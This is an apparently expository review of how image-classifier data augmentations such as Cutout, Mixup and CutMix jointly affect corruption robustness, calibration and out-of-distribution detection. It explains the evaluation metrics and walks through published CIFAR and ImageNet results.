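# Data augmentation and its joint effects on robustness, calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

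## What the three properties are and how they are measured

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, such as photographs that have been cropped, flipped, distorted or blended with other pictures. Engineers adopted it mainly to raise accuracy on new data. Researchers have since asked whether it also improves three other properties of a classifier. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the input changes, for instance when a photograph is noisy or blurred. Calibration is how closely a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is identifying inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Some augmentations improve one of these properties and damage another, and how well a method appears to work can depend on which test is used.

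Most of the models at issue are image classifiers. A classifier takes an input and picks one of $K$ classes fixed in advance. The last layer of the network outputs one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, wolf and cat become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the model predicts "dog" with 66.5% confidence. The formula divides all the probability among the listed classes, with no option for "none of these", so the three probabilities sum to 1 even when the photograph shows a teapot.

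Research on machine-learning safety treats these properties as related. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) groups them with consistent predictions and resistance to deliberate attack as "safety measures", because a deployed model needs all of them and earlier work had mostly pursued them one at a time. The properties also complement each other. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, which works only if low confidence is a reliable sign of likely error. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a food-sorting line that encounters a foreign object, which might be an allergen. None of the classifier's labels fits the object, so the system has to detect that it is foreign. A training method that reduces errors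 on foggy images but makes the warning signals for the remaining errors unreliable may leave the whole system no safer.

### Robustness

Nearly all the experiments use ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

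Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard robustness test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and four add blur (from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion or fast zoom). Another four are grouped as weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and the last four are digital (changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the CIFAR test sets. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in error from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C.

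The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, makes results on different corruptions comparable, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. AlexNet itself therefore scores 100%. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used for most of the ImageNet results in this literature, scored 76.7% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's measurements.

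ResNet-50's lower mCE partly reflects its better accuracy on clean images, where its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the increase in error over clean images, which they call relative mCE, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. An augmentation can therefore lower mCE simply by making the model more accurate overall. The mCE reported for ResNet-50 with ordinary training also varies, from 76.7% in the 2019 benchmark paper to 78.2% in *PixMix* and 80.6% in *AugMix*, so a difference of two or three points between papers means little. On CIFAR, "mCE" is a plain average error rate, not divided by AlexNet's.

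Another problem with CIFAR-C is that its severity levels are not comparable across corruption types, as Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in an appendix to *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. At the same nominal severity, accuracy differs between corruption types by more than 40 percentage points in extreme cases. Most baseline models already reach about 95% at severity 1, so that fifth of the benchmark leaves little room to measure improvement. Hu and colleagues reset the levels so that a ResNet's accuracy falls in even steps from about 85% to 50% on CIFAR-10-C and from 60% to 20% on CIFAR-100-C. The new levels are better matched, but not fully. At the new severity 5, accuracy across the 15 corruptions ranges from 46.6% to 54.7% for ResNet-18, but from 39.7% to 57.2% for the deeper ResNet-50. Most published CIFAR-C results, including those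 that established the best-known augmentations, use the original levels.

All of these tests are meant to measure how well a model handles damage it was not trained on. A lab could get an excellent score by adding the 15 corruptions to its training data, but the score would not show how the model handles any other corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the test corruptions, and they cite earlier work in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope with other kinds. *AugMix* follows this rule by excluding contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations (Cutout blanks out a square of the image) from its set of distortions, and by using no noise or blur.

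Removing exact matches may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 models on various distortions, none of them motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Models trained on geometric distortions did much better than the baseline, while models trained on colour changes did not improve on it. Geometric distortions helped because the training recipe overlaid several distorted copies of an image, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look like a blur.

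To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues formed all 512 subsets of nine simple distortions. For each subset, they measured the distance in a trained network's feature space between a corruption and the most similar augmented sample. Error tended to be lower when this distance was shorter, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A few similar samples can be enough to keep error low. In a training mix of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. This evidence suggests that the exclusion rule is too narrow, since it allows training on distortions such as uniform noise, which looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

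To address this, Mintun and colleagues built a second test set, written ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ or CIFAR-10-$\bar{\text{C}}$ and pronounced "C-bar". They made 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a baseline model does about equally well on both sets (58.1% error on C, 57.7% on C-bar). All seven augmentation schemes they tested on ImageNet had higher error on C-bar than on C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Models that are robust for other reasons, such as size or extra data, did not do consistently worse on C-bar, so it is unlikely that C-bar is just harder. Most of the schemes still beat the baseline on C-bar, but the margin can depend on one or two corruptions. With two of the ten removed, a learned augmentation policy called AutoAugment had 57.3% error and the baseline had 57.4%.

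Other test sets change the image in other ways. ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet's object classes, among them paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys, and the score is the plain error rate. The sets ending in -P test whether predictions stay the same under tiny changes. Each example is a short sequence of frames, more than 30 in ImageNet-P, in which the picture gradually tilts, slides, brightens or undergoes one of seven other perturbations. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability for perturbation $p$ is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class changes:

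$$\mathrm{FP}_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right], \qquad \mathrm{FR}_p = \frac{\mathrm{FP}_p}{\mathrm{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p}$$

The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the flip rates $\mathrm{FR}_p$ over the ten perturbations. Noise has no natural order in time, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. A ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when they differed only by a slight change of scale. The measure ignores whether answers are correct, so a network that gave every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero.

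Corruptions are average-case tests, since nobody chooses the fog to fool a particular network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a worst-case test. The attacking program computes how the model's loss changes with each pixel, nudges every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has moved too far back to the permitted limit (the "projection"), and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

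In the *PixMix* experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used a 20-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The baseline CIFAR-10 model misclassified 91.3% of the attacked images, and on ImageNet the accuracy of every method they tested fell to zero.

### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. With a finite test set nobody can check that for every value of $p$, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ with the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The two common summaries are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration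 error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

Here are ten invented predictions in two bins, one for confidence up to 50% and one for anything higher.

| Bin | Confidences (%) | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
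| Low | 40, 42, 45, 48, 50 | 45% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 points |
| High | 90, 94, 95, 97, 99 | 95% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 35 points |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 5% + ½ × 35% = 20%. The RMS error is the square root of ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.35², which is 25%. The RMS error is higher because squaring gives the large gap more weight.

Both summaries depend on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and Hu and colleagues use ten, while *AugMix* puts 100 predictions in each bin, whatever range of confidence they span. An ECE from one paper can't be compared with an RMS error from another, and even two ECEs may not be comparable. A low error on either measure does not imply high accuracy. A network that guesses at random among ten classes and always reports 10% confidence is well calibrated, though it is right only 10% of the time.

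Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues trace part of this to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence in those correct answers. This high confidence carries over to new images, some of which the network misclassifies. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%. Calibration error is higher on corrupted images. In *AugMix*, ordinary training gave an RMS calibration error, averaged across four architectures, of 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C.

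There is a cheap repair, called temperature scaling. After training, one divides all the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_k\ \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give the dog a probability of 50.6% instead of 66.5%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. One chooses the $T$ that gives the correct labels in a held-out set the highest likelihood. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% and that of an ImageNet ResNet-152 from 5.5% to 1.9%. The computation took a fraction of a second.

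In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling has a single best temperature as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the model makes no errors, the best temperature is zero, and the recalibrated model becomes completely certain of every prediction. This is a real danger when the held-out set is small. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class.

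An augmentation whose only benefit is lower calibration error on clean images competes with temperature scaling, which takes almost no computation and needs no retraining. Calibration on corrupted images is a harder test. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test data, so a temperature fitted to clean photographs is not guaranteed to work on foggy ones.

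### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The simplest score is the confidence itself, $S(x)=\max_k p_k$, called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for catching both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. They also warned that the raw probabilities are misleading when taken at face value, because wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs often get high ones. Detection therefore relies on familiar inputs getting even higher ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat. Other detectors use the logits or the network's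 internal features.

The main summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{in}})>S(x_{\text{out}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(S(x_{\text{in}})=S(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes methods easier to compare but leaves out a choice that users have to make. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. The least confident 5% of familiar images determine the threshold, so a model with very low confidence on a few images from known classes can have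 a poor FPR95 and a respectable AUROC.

Results also depend on which data count as unfamiliar. Near-OOD data resemble the training classes more closely than far-OOD data do. For models trained on ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues use SSB-Hard and NINCO as near sets, and iNaturalist (photographs of nature), Textures and OpenImage-O as far sets. They add an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, plus synthetic images that imitate sensor failures, among other things. The *PixMix* evaluation averages over seven sets, three of computer-generated noise or blobs and four of textures, house numbers and scenes. Most of these are far-OOD, so a high average is good evidence that a model can distinguish a photograph of an animal from static, but weaker evidence that it would detect a species it was never trained on.

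### How the properties come apart

None of these metrics determines another. mCE depends only on which class the model ranks highest, so temperature scaling can reduce ECE by a factor of ten without changing mCE. Out-of-distribution detection depends on the model's outputs for inputs from outside its classes. Neither mCE nor ECE includes these inputs, because they have no correct label to compare with the prediction.

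The ten predictions in the table show that calibration can change while detection stays the same. If four unfamiliar images get confidences of 35%, 43%, 60% and 96%, there are 40 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The familiar image has the higher confidence in 25 of them, so the AUROC is 62.5%. Replacing every confidence $c$ by $0.22+0.4c$ lowers the average confidence in the two bins from 45% to 40% and from 95% to 60%. These new averages equal the accuracies, so the ECE falls from 20% to zero. The AUROC stays at 62.5% because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which any strictly increasing rescaling preserves.

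With two classes, temperature scaling is a rescaling of this kind. With more classes, it can change which inputs have higher confidence, because it acts on the logits and its effect on the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. One image has probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and another has 38%, 30%, 26% and 6%. The first image has the higher confidence before scaling, but at a temperature of 3 its confidence is 29.6%, below the second image's 29.9%.

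It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues from a similar case that such swaps affect only a tiny fraction of inputs. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a visible drop in the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, from 0.841 to 0.789. But that was at a temperature of about 15, in predictive-coding networks (an unconventional, brain-inspired design), and the comparison involved no unfamiliar inputs. For an ordinary classifier, it seems reasonable to expect a moderate temperature to change calibration a lot and detection by maximum softmax probability only a little.

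Damaged pictures of known classes create a different kind of conflict. Suppose the example also includes five blurred photographs of familiar objects, with rescaled confidences of 34%, 37%, 41%, 43% and 45%, and the model classifies two of the five correctly. Average confidence and accuracy are both 40%, which is ideal calibration because the confidence reflects how hard the pictures are. But the same confidences are poor for detection. The four unfamiliar images have rescaled confidences of 36%, 39.2%, 46% and 60.4%, so a blurred photograph has higher confidence than an unfamiliar image in only 7 of 20 pairs, and a detector based on confidence would tend to reject the blurred dog before the teapot.

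Whether rejecting the blurred dog is a mistake depends on the application. If a person reviews everything the detector rejects, it may be sensible. Standard tests don't cover this case, because they compare unfamiliar images only with clean familiar ones. A stricter variant, full-spectrum detection, also includes corrupted or restyled images of the known classes, such as those in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which the detector has to accept while still rejecting new classes. In the example, the familiar image now gets the higher confidence in 32 of 60 pairs, and the AUROC drops from 62.5% to 53%, barely better than guessing. An augmentation that makes a network more confident on distorted images of known classes should help, unless it raises confidence on unfamiliar images by just as much.

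## The 2019 comparison of Cutout, Mixup and CutMix

By 2019 researchers had several ways of altering training images to raise accuracy with little extra compute, but they had rarely checked how these affected robustness or uncertainty. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) tested Cutout, Mixup and CutMix on the same network for corruption robustness, calibration and OOD detection. None of the three improved every property. Mixup did best on corrupted images and worst at OOD detection, while CutMix did best at OOD detection but made more errors than the baseline on corrupted images.

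### How the methods alter an image

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be 32×32 photographs of a dog and a cat, with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$. Each label is a list of target probabilities, so $y_A$ has 1 for dog and 0 for every other class.

Cutout sets a square of the dog photograph to zero and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A, \qquad \tilde y = y_A$$

$M$ is a grid with 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A 16×16 square removes a quarter of the picture's 1,024 pixels. This is meant to make the network use the whole object rather than just one telling feature, such as the dog's head. The program picks the square's centre at random, so part of the square can fall outside the picture. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, found this overhang critical to good accuracy. Their explanation is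 that the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend the two photographs and blend their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

The program draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution. In the CIFAR experiments $\alpha$ was 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 80 in the cat picture becomes 170. The mixed picture looks like a double exposure, and its target is 75% dog and 25% cat.

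CutMix combines the two ideas. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, fill the hole with a patch from the other photograph and split the label by area:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

In a picture of width $W$ and height $H$, the patch measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, each side is $32\times\sqrt{0.25}=16$ pixels. The program copies a 16×16 piece of the cat photograph into the same position in the dog photograph, and the target is again 75% dog and 25% cat. If half the patch falls outside the picture, only 128 cat pixels remain, and the program corrects the target to 87.5% dog and 12.5% cat. The label depends only on area, so a patch that shows only the carpet beside the cat still counts as cat.

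Chun and colleagues also combined these augmentations with two techniques that don't change the images. Label smoothing, from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 classes, the target is 90.1% for the correct class and 0.1% for each of the others. *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning* (Yamada, Iwamura and colleagues, 2018) introduced the second technique, ShakeDrop. During training, it multiplies the outputs of randomly chosen blocks in the network by random numbers, and their gradients by different random numbers.

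### Results on CIFAR-100

Chun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a strong image classifier with 26.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-100 for 300 passes through the data. Every run used random crops and flips unless they say otherwise. They averaged the error on corrupted images over all 75 versions of the test set and computed ECE with 20 bins.

The comparison used the maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar images, as in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It tested detection on seven sets of unfamiliar images. Five contain photographs: a cropped and a shrunken version each of Tiny ImageNet (objects) and LSUN (scenes), and a shrunken version of iSUN (scenes). The other two contain Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The detection error is the share of wrong decisions at the best possible threshold, with familiar and unfamiliar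 images weighted equally. It cannot exceed 50%, because a detector that accepts every image already achieves that.

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ECE (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 45.11 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 7.67 | 28.73 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 4.92 | 10.95 |

Only Mixup lowered the error on corrupted images, and only CutMix lowered the detection error. All three lowered ECE, but Cutout and Mixup did so by a third of a point or less. Chun and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so differences that small may be chance. The differences in detection error are too large to dismiss as chance, with Mixup more than doubling the baseline's error.

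The crops and flips in the baseline are also augmentations, and they come closer to improving every property. Without them, the network had a clean error of 21.83%, a CIFAR-100-C error of 48.71%, an ECE of 7.99% and a detection error of 26.91%. Adding them reduced the CIFAR-100-C error by 3.6 points and the detection error by almost 9, and left calibration unchanged. Augmentation therefore does not inherently put these properties in conflict.

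A method can also improve one kind of robustness without improving another. When Chun and colleagues blanked a 16×16 square in the centre of each test image, the baseline's error was 72.2%, Cutout's 27.0% and CutMix's 32.2%. Cutout's result is unsurprising because it trains on almost the same damage. CutMix did nearly as well without training on blank squares. Yun and colleagues say CutMix improves robustness to input corruptions, but they tested it on blanked images, mixed images and a one-step gradient attack, not on the noise, blur and weather of ImageNet-C. The attack results also depend on the dataset. Under attack, CutMix raised accuracy from 8.2% to 31.0% on ImageNet, but raised error from 84.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-100.

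### The combination that nearly works

None of the 21 other training recipes in Chun and colleagues' table beat the baseline on all three measures. Cutout with ShakeDrop and label smoothing came closest, doing worse than the baseline only on out-of-distribution detection, by 0.35 points. It also had the lowest clean error of all the recipes. The table below shows the effect of each component.

| Added to the baseline | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ECE (%) | Detection error (%) |
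|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.45 | 45.11 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 51.65 | 7.67 | 28.73 |
| Cutout, label smoothing | 15.61 | 48.74 | 4.24 | 17.92 |
| Cutout, ShakeDrop | 15.91 | 50.00 | 6.63 | 19.55 |
| ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 15.05 | 43.74 | 2.53 | 25.59 |
| All three | 13.49 | 43.86 | 1.45 | 18.40 |

Cutout does not explain the gain in corruption robustness, since ShakeDrop and label smoothing reached 43.74% without it. It did improve detection, lowering the error by 7.2 points when added to ShakeDrop and label smoothing, although on its own it raised the error by 10.7 points. Whether Cutout helps or harms detection therefore depends on the methods used with it, and tests of single augmentations can't be used to predict how a combination will behave.

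CutMix with ShakeDrop also came close, at 43.36% on corrupted images, 2.46% ECE and 19.82% detection error. ShakeDrop restored the corruption robustness that CutMix had lost, but detection went from much better than the baseline to slightly worse than it.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from label smoothing, which by itself cut the baseline's ECE from 8.00% to 2.51%. But label smoothing raised ECE from 7.89% to 15.20% when added to Mixup, and from 4.92% to 7.91% when added to CutMix. Chun and colleagues suggest that Mixup's blended labels already lower confidence, so smoothing them further leaves the network underconfident. They report no results with temperature scaling, which might have brought the baseline's ECE down as far. The combination's ECE of 1.45% is therefore weaker evidence for the augmentation than it looks.

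### Training on the expected problem

Another approach is to train directly on the kind of input that causes trouble. Chun and colleagues did this for corruptions by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. The average error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 45.1% to 42.0%, but the gain was confined almost entirely to noise:

| Training | Noise error (%) | Blur error (%) | Weather error (%) | Digital error (%) |
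|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.62 | 46.77 | 30.66 | 38.65 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.63 | 48.42 | 31.54 | 38.48 |
| Cutout | 89.77 | 51.40 | 34.24 | 43.20 |

Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruptions, so a 20-point drop in error on noise lowers the average error by about 4 points, which is more than the whole improvement. Errors on blur and weather rose slightly. Training on Gaussian noise also breaks the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions. The other measures all got worse, with clean error rising to 19.5%, ECE to 9.8% and detection error to 25.2%. Mixup had nearly the same average error on corrupted images, 42.8%, without training on any noise.

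For detection, the corresponding idea is to train on known outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a term to the loss that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on unfamiliar images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

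Here $\mathcal U$ gives every class the same probability, KL measures how far the network's prediction is from $\mathcal U$, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. Chun and colleagues tried two sources of outliers: photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and images from a generative network. Both gave poor results on every measure. With house numbers, clean error was 38.8%, CIFAR-100-C error 67.0%, ECE 46.4% and detection error 43.5%. With generated images, the corresponding figures were 34.8%, 57.1%, 38.2% and 33.4%.

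The network's ECE of 46.4% is too high to come from overconfidence alone. Because the network is right 61.2% of the time and confidence stops at 100%, it can be overconfident by at most 38.8 points on average. It must therefore have been underconfident on many familiar images. The training signal meant to lower confidence on house numbers seems to have lowered it on the CIFAR-100 classes too. That points to a failure of this particular training set-up more than to a general defect of outlier training.

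Earlier experiments had shown how much the choice of outliers matters. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers, its AUROC on house numbers rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, which it had not trained on, fell from 39.6% to 31.8%. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, whereas it collapsed in the experiments by Chun and colleagues.

Much larger and more varied outlier sets do help. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network on assorted web images, which raised its average AUROC on other unfamiliar sets from 73.1% to 87.9%. They chose the weight of the penalty so that accuracy barely changed. In a separate experiment, outliers from a generative network raised AUROC only from 67.2% to 69.3%. Using CIFAR-10 images as the outliers hardly helped.

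### Detection on noise and on photographs

The original CutMix paper gives fuller detection results for the same four kinds of training. It should not count as a second test, because it comes from the same research team and its detection accuracies are 100% minus the detection errors that Chun and colleagues report. But Yun and colleagues also list results for each of the seven unfamiliar sets, so the photographs and the noise can be averaged separately.

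| Training | FPR95, all seven sets (%) | AUROC, all seven sets (%) | AUROC, five photograph sets (%) | AUROC, two noise sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 |
| Cutout | 81.2 | 68.7 | 84.2 | 30.0 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 49.3 | 64.1 | 12.1 |
| CutMix | 31.0 | 94.4 | 92.3 | 99.8 |

Cutout's poor average came almost entirely from noise images. On photographs, its AUROC was only 2 points below the baseline's, and its detection error was 22.0%, compared with 21.1% for the baseline. Someone who expects unfamiliar objects but no noise images would have little reason to avoid it. Mixup's problem is more serious because it also lost 22 points of AUROC on photographs. On uniform noise, its AUROC was 0.8%, which means that a noise image almost always got higher confidence than a CIFAR-100 test image. CutMix improved on the baseline for all seven sets.

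The detection error doesn't fully show this. Mixup scored 50% on uniform noise, the same as a detector that accepts everything, although its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Chun and colleagues also chose the best threshold separately for each training method, which a user could do only with examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) instead defines detection error at the threshold where 95% of familiar images pass. By that definition, the false positive rates in the table give errors of 39.4% for the baseline, 43.1% for Cutout, 46.6% for Mixup and 18.0% for CutMix. These errors are much higher, but the order is the same, so choosing the best threshold doesn't explain CutMix's lead.

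### One network and one detector

The choice of detector is a bigger concern. ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, divides the logits by a large temperature and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. This shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images. Without retraining, ODIN raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 70.6% to 91.5% on shrunken LSUN scenes. CutMix gained 7.3 points on the same scenes, though with a different network and a higher initial AUROC. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set, which inflates its scores, and *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) warns that the usual detection tests are prone to over-optimistic results. Still, changing the detector can matter as much as changing the augmentation. Chun and colleagues used only the simplest detector,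 and Krumpl and colleagues later found that detection was poor with CutMix on ImageNet.

All the calibration and detection results also come from a single architecture, and the hole size may have put Cutout at a disadvantage. Yun and colleagues report using 16×16 holes. DeVries and Taylor had tuned the size on CIFAR-100 and chose 8×8, because telling 100 similar classes apart depends more on small details. DeVries and Taylor also found that accuracy falls below the baseline's once the hole is too large. This might explain why Cutout failed to improve even the clean error here, and a smaller hole might also have harmed accuracy less on corrupted images.

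Chun and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Mixup again helped on corrupted images, with an mCE of 71.9% against 77.6% for the baseline. Cutout (78.0%) and CutMix (78.3%) raised mCE by less than a point, whereas on CIFAR-100-C they had raised error by 5 or 6 points. Label smoothing had slightly increased errors on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but on ImageNet it lowered mCE to 74.4%, and to 69.1% when combined with Mixup. On CIFAR-100, adding label smoothing to Mixup had nearly doubled the calibration error. Chun and colleagues measured only accuracy and robustness for the ImageNet networks, not ECE or detection, so we don't know whether this combination, which did best on corrupted ImageNet images, also increases calibration error there.

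## Mixup: blended labels, confidence and detection

Mixup lowers a network's confidence by training it on labels that almost never give one class full probability. This counteracts the overconfidence of ordinary networks on corrupted images. But it can leave the network badly underconfident on clean images, which a good CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly about 95% of the time. Low confidence on familiar images also makes unfamiliar ones harder to detect. Both problems depend on how strongly mixup blends the images. A variant called RegMixup, which also trains on unblended images, largely avoids them.

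### How blended labels lower confidence

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y_k$ is the target probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the network's own. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the target is 100% dog and the loss is $-\log p_{\text{dog}}$, so more confidence always lowers it. For a blend with a target of 75% dog and 25% cat, the loss is

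$$L = -0.75\log p_{\text{dog}} - 0.25\log p_{\text{cat}}$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives 75% to dog and 25% to cat. Giving 99% to dog and 1% to cat would roughly double the loss to 1.16.

In the usual CIFAR setting, the mixing weight $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the larger of the two label weights, $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, averages 0.75. About one random CIFAR-10 pair in ten has two images of the same class. The blended label then gives that class a weight of 1, which raises the overall average to 0.775. A network that matched its training labels would therefore be about 77.5% confident on blended images, on average.

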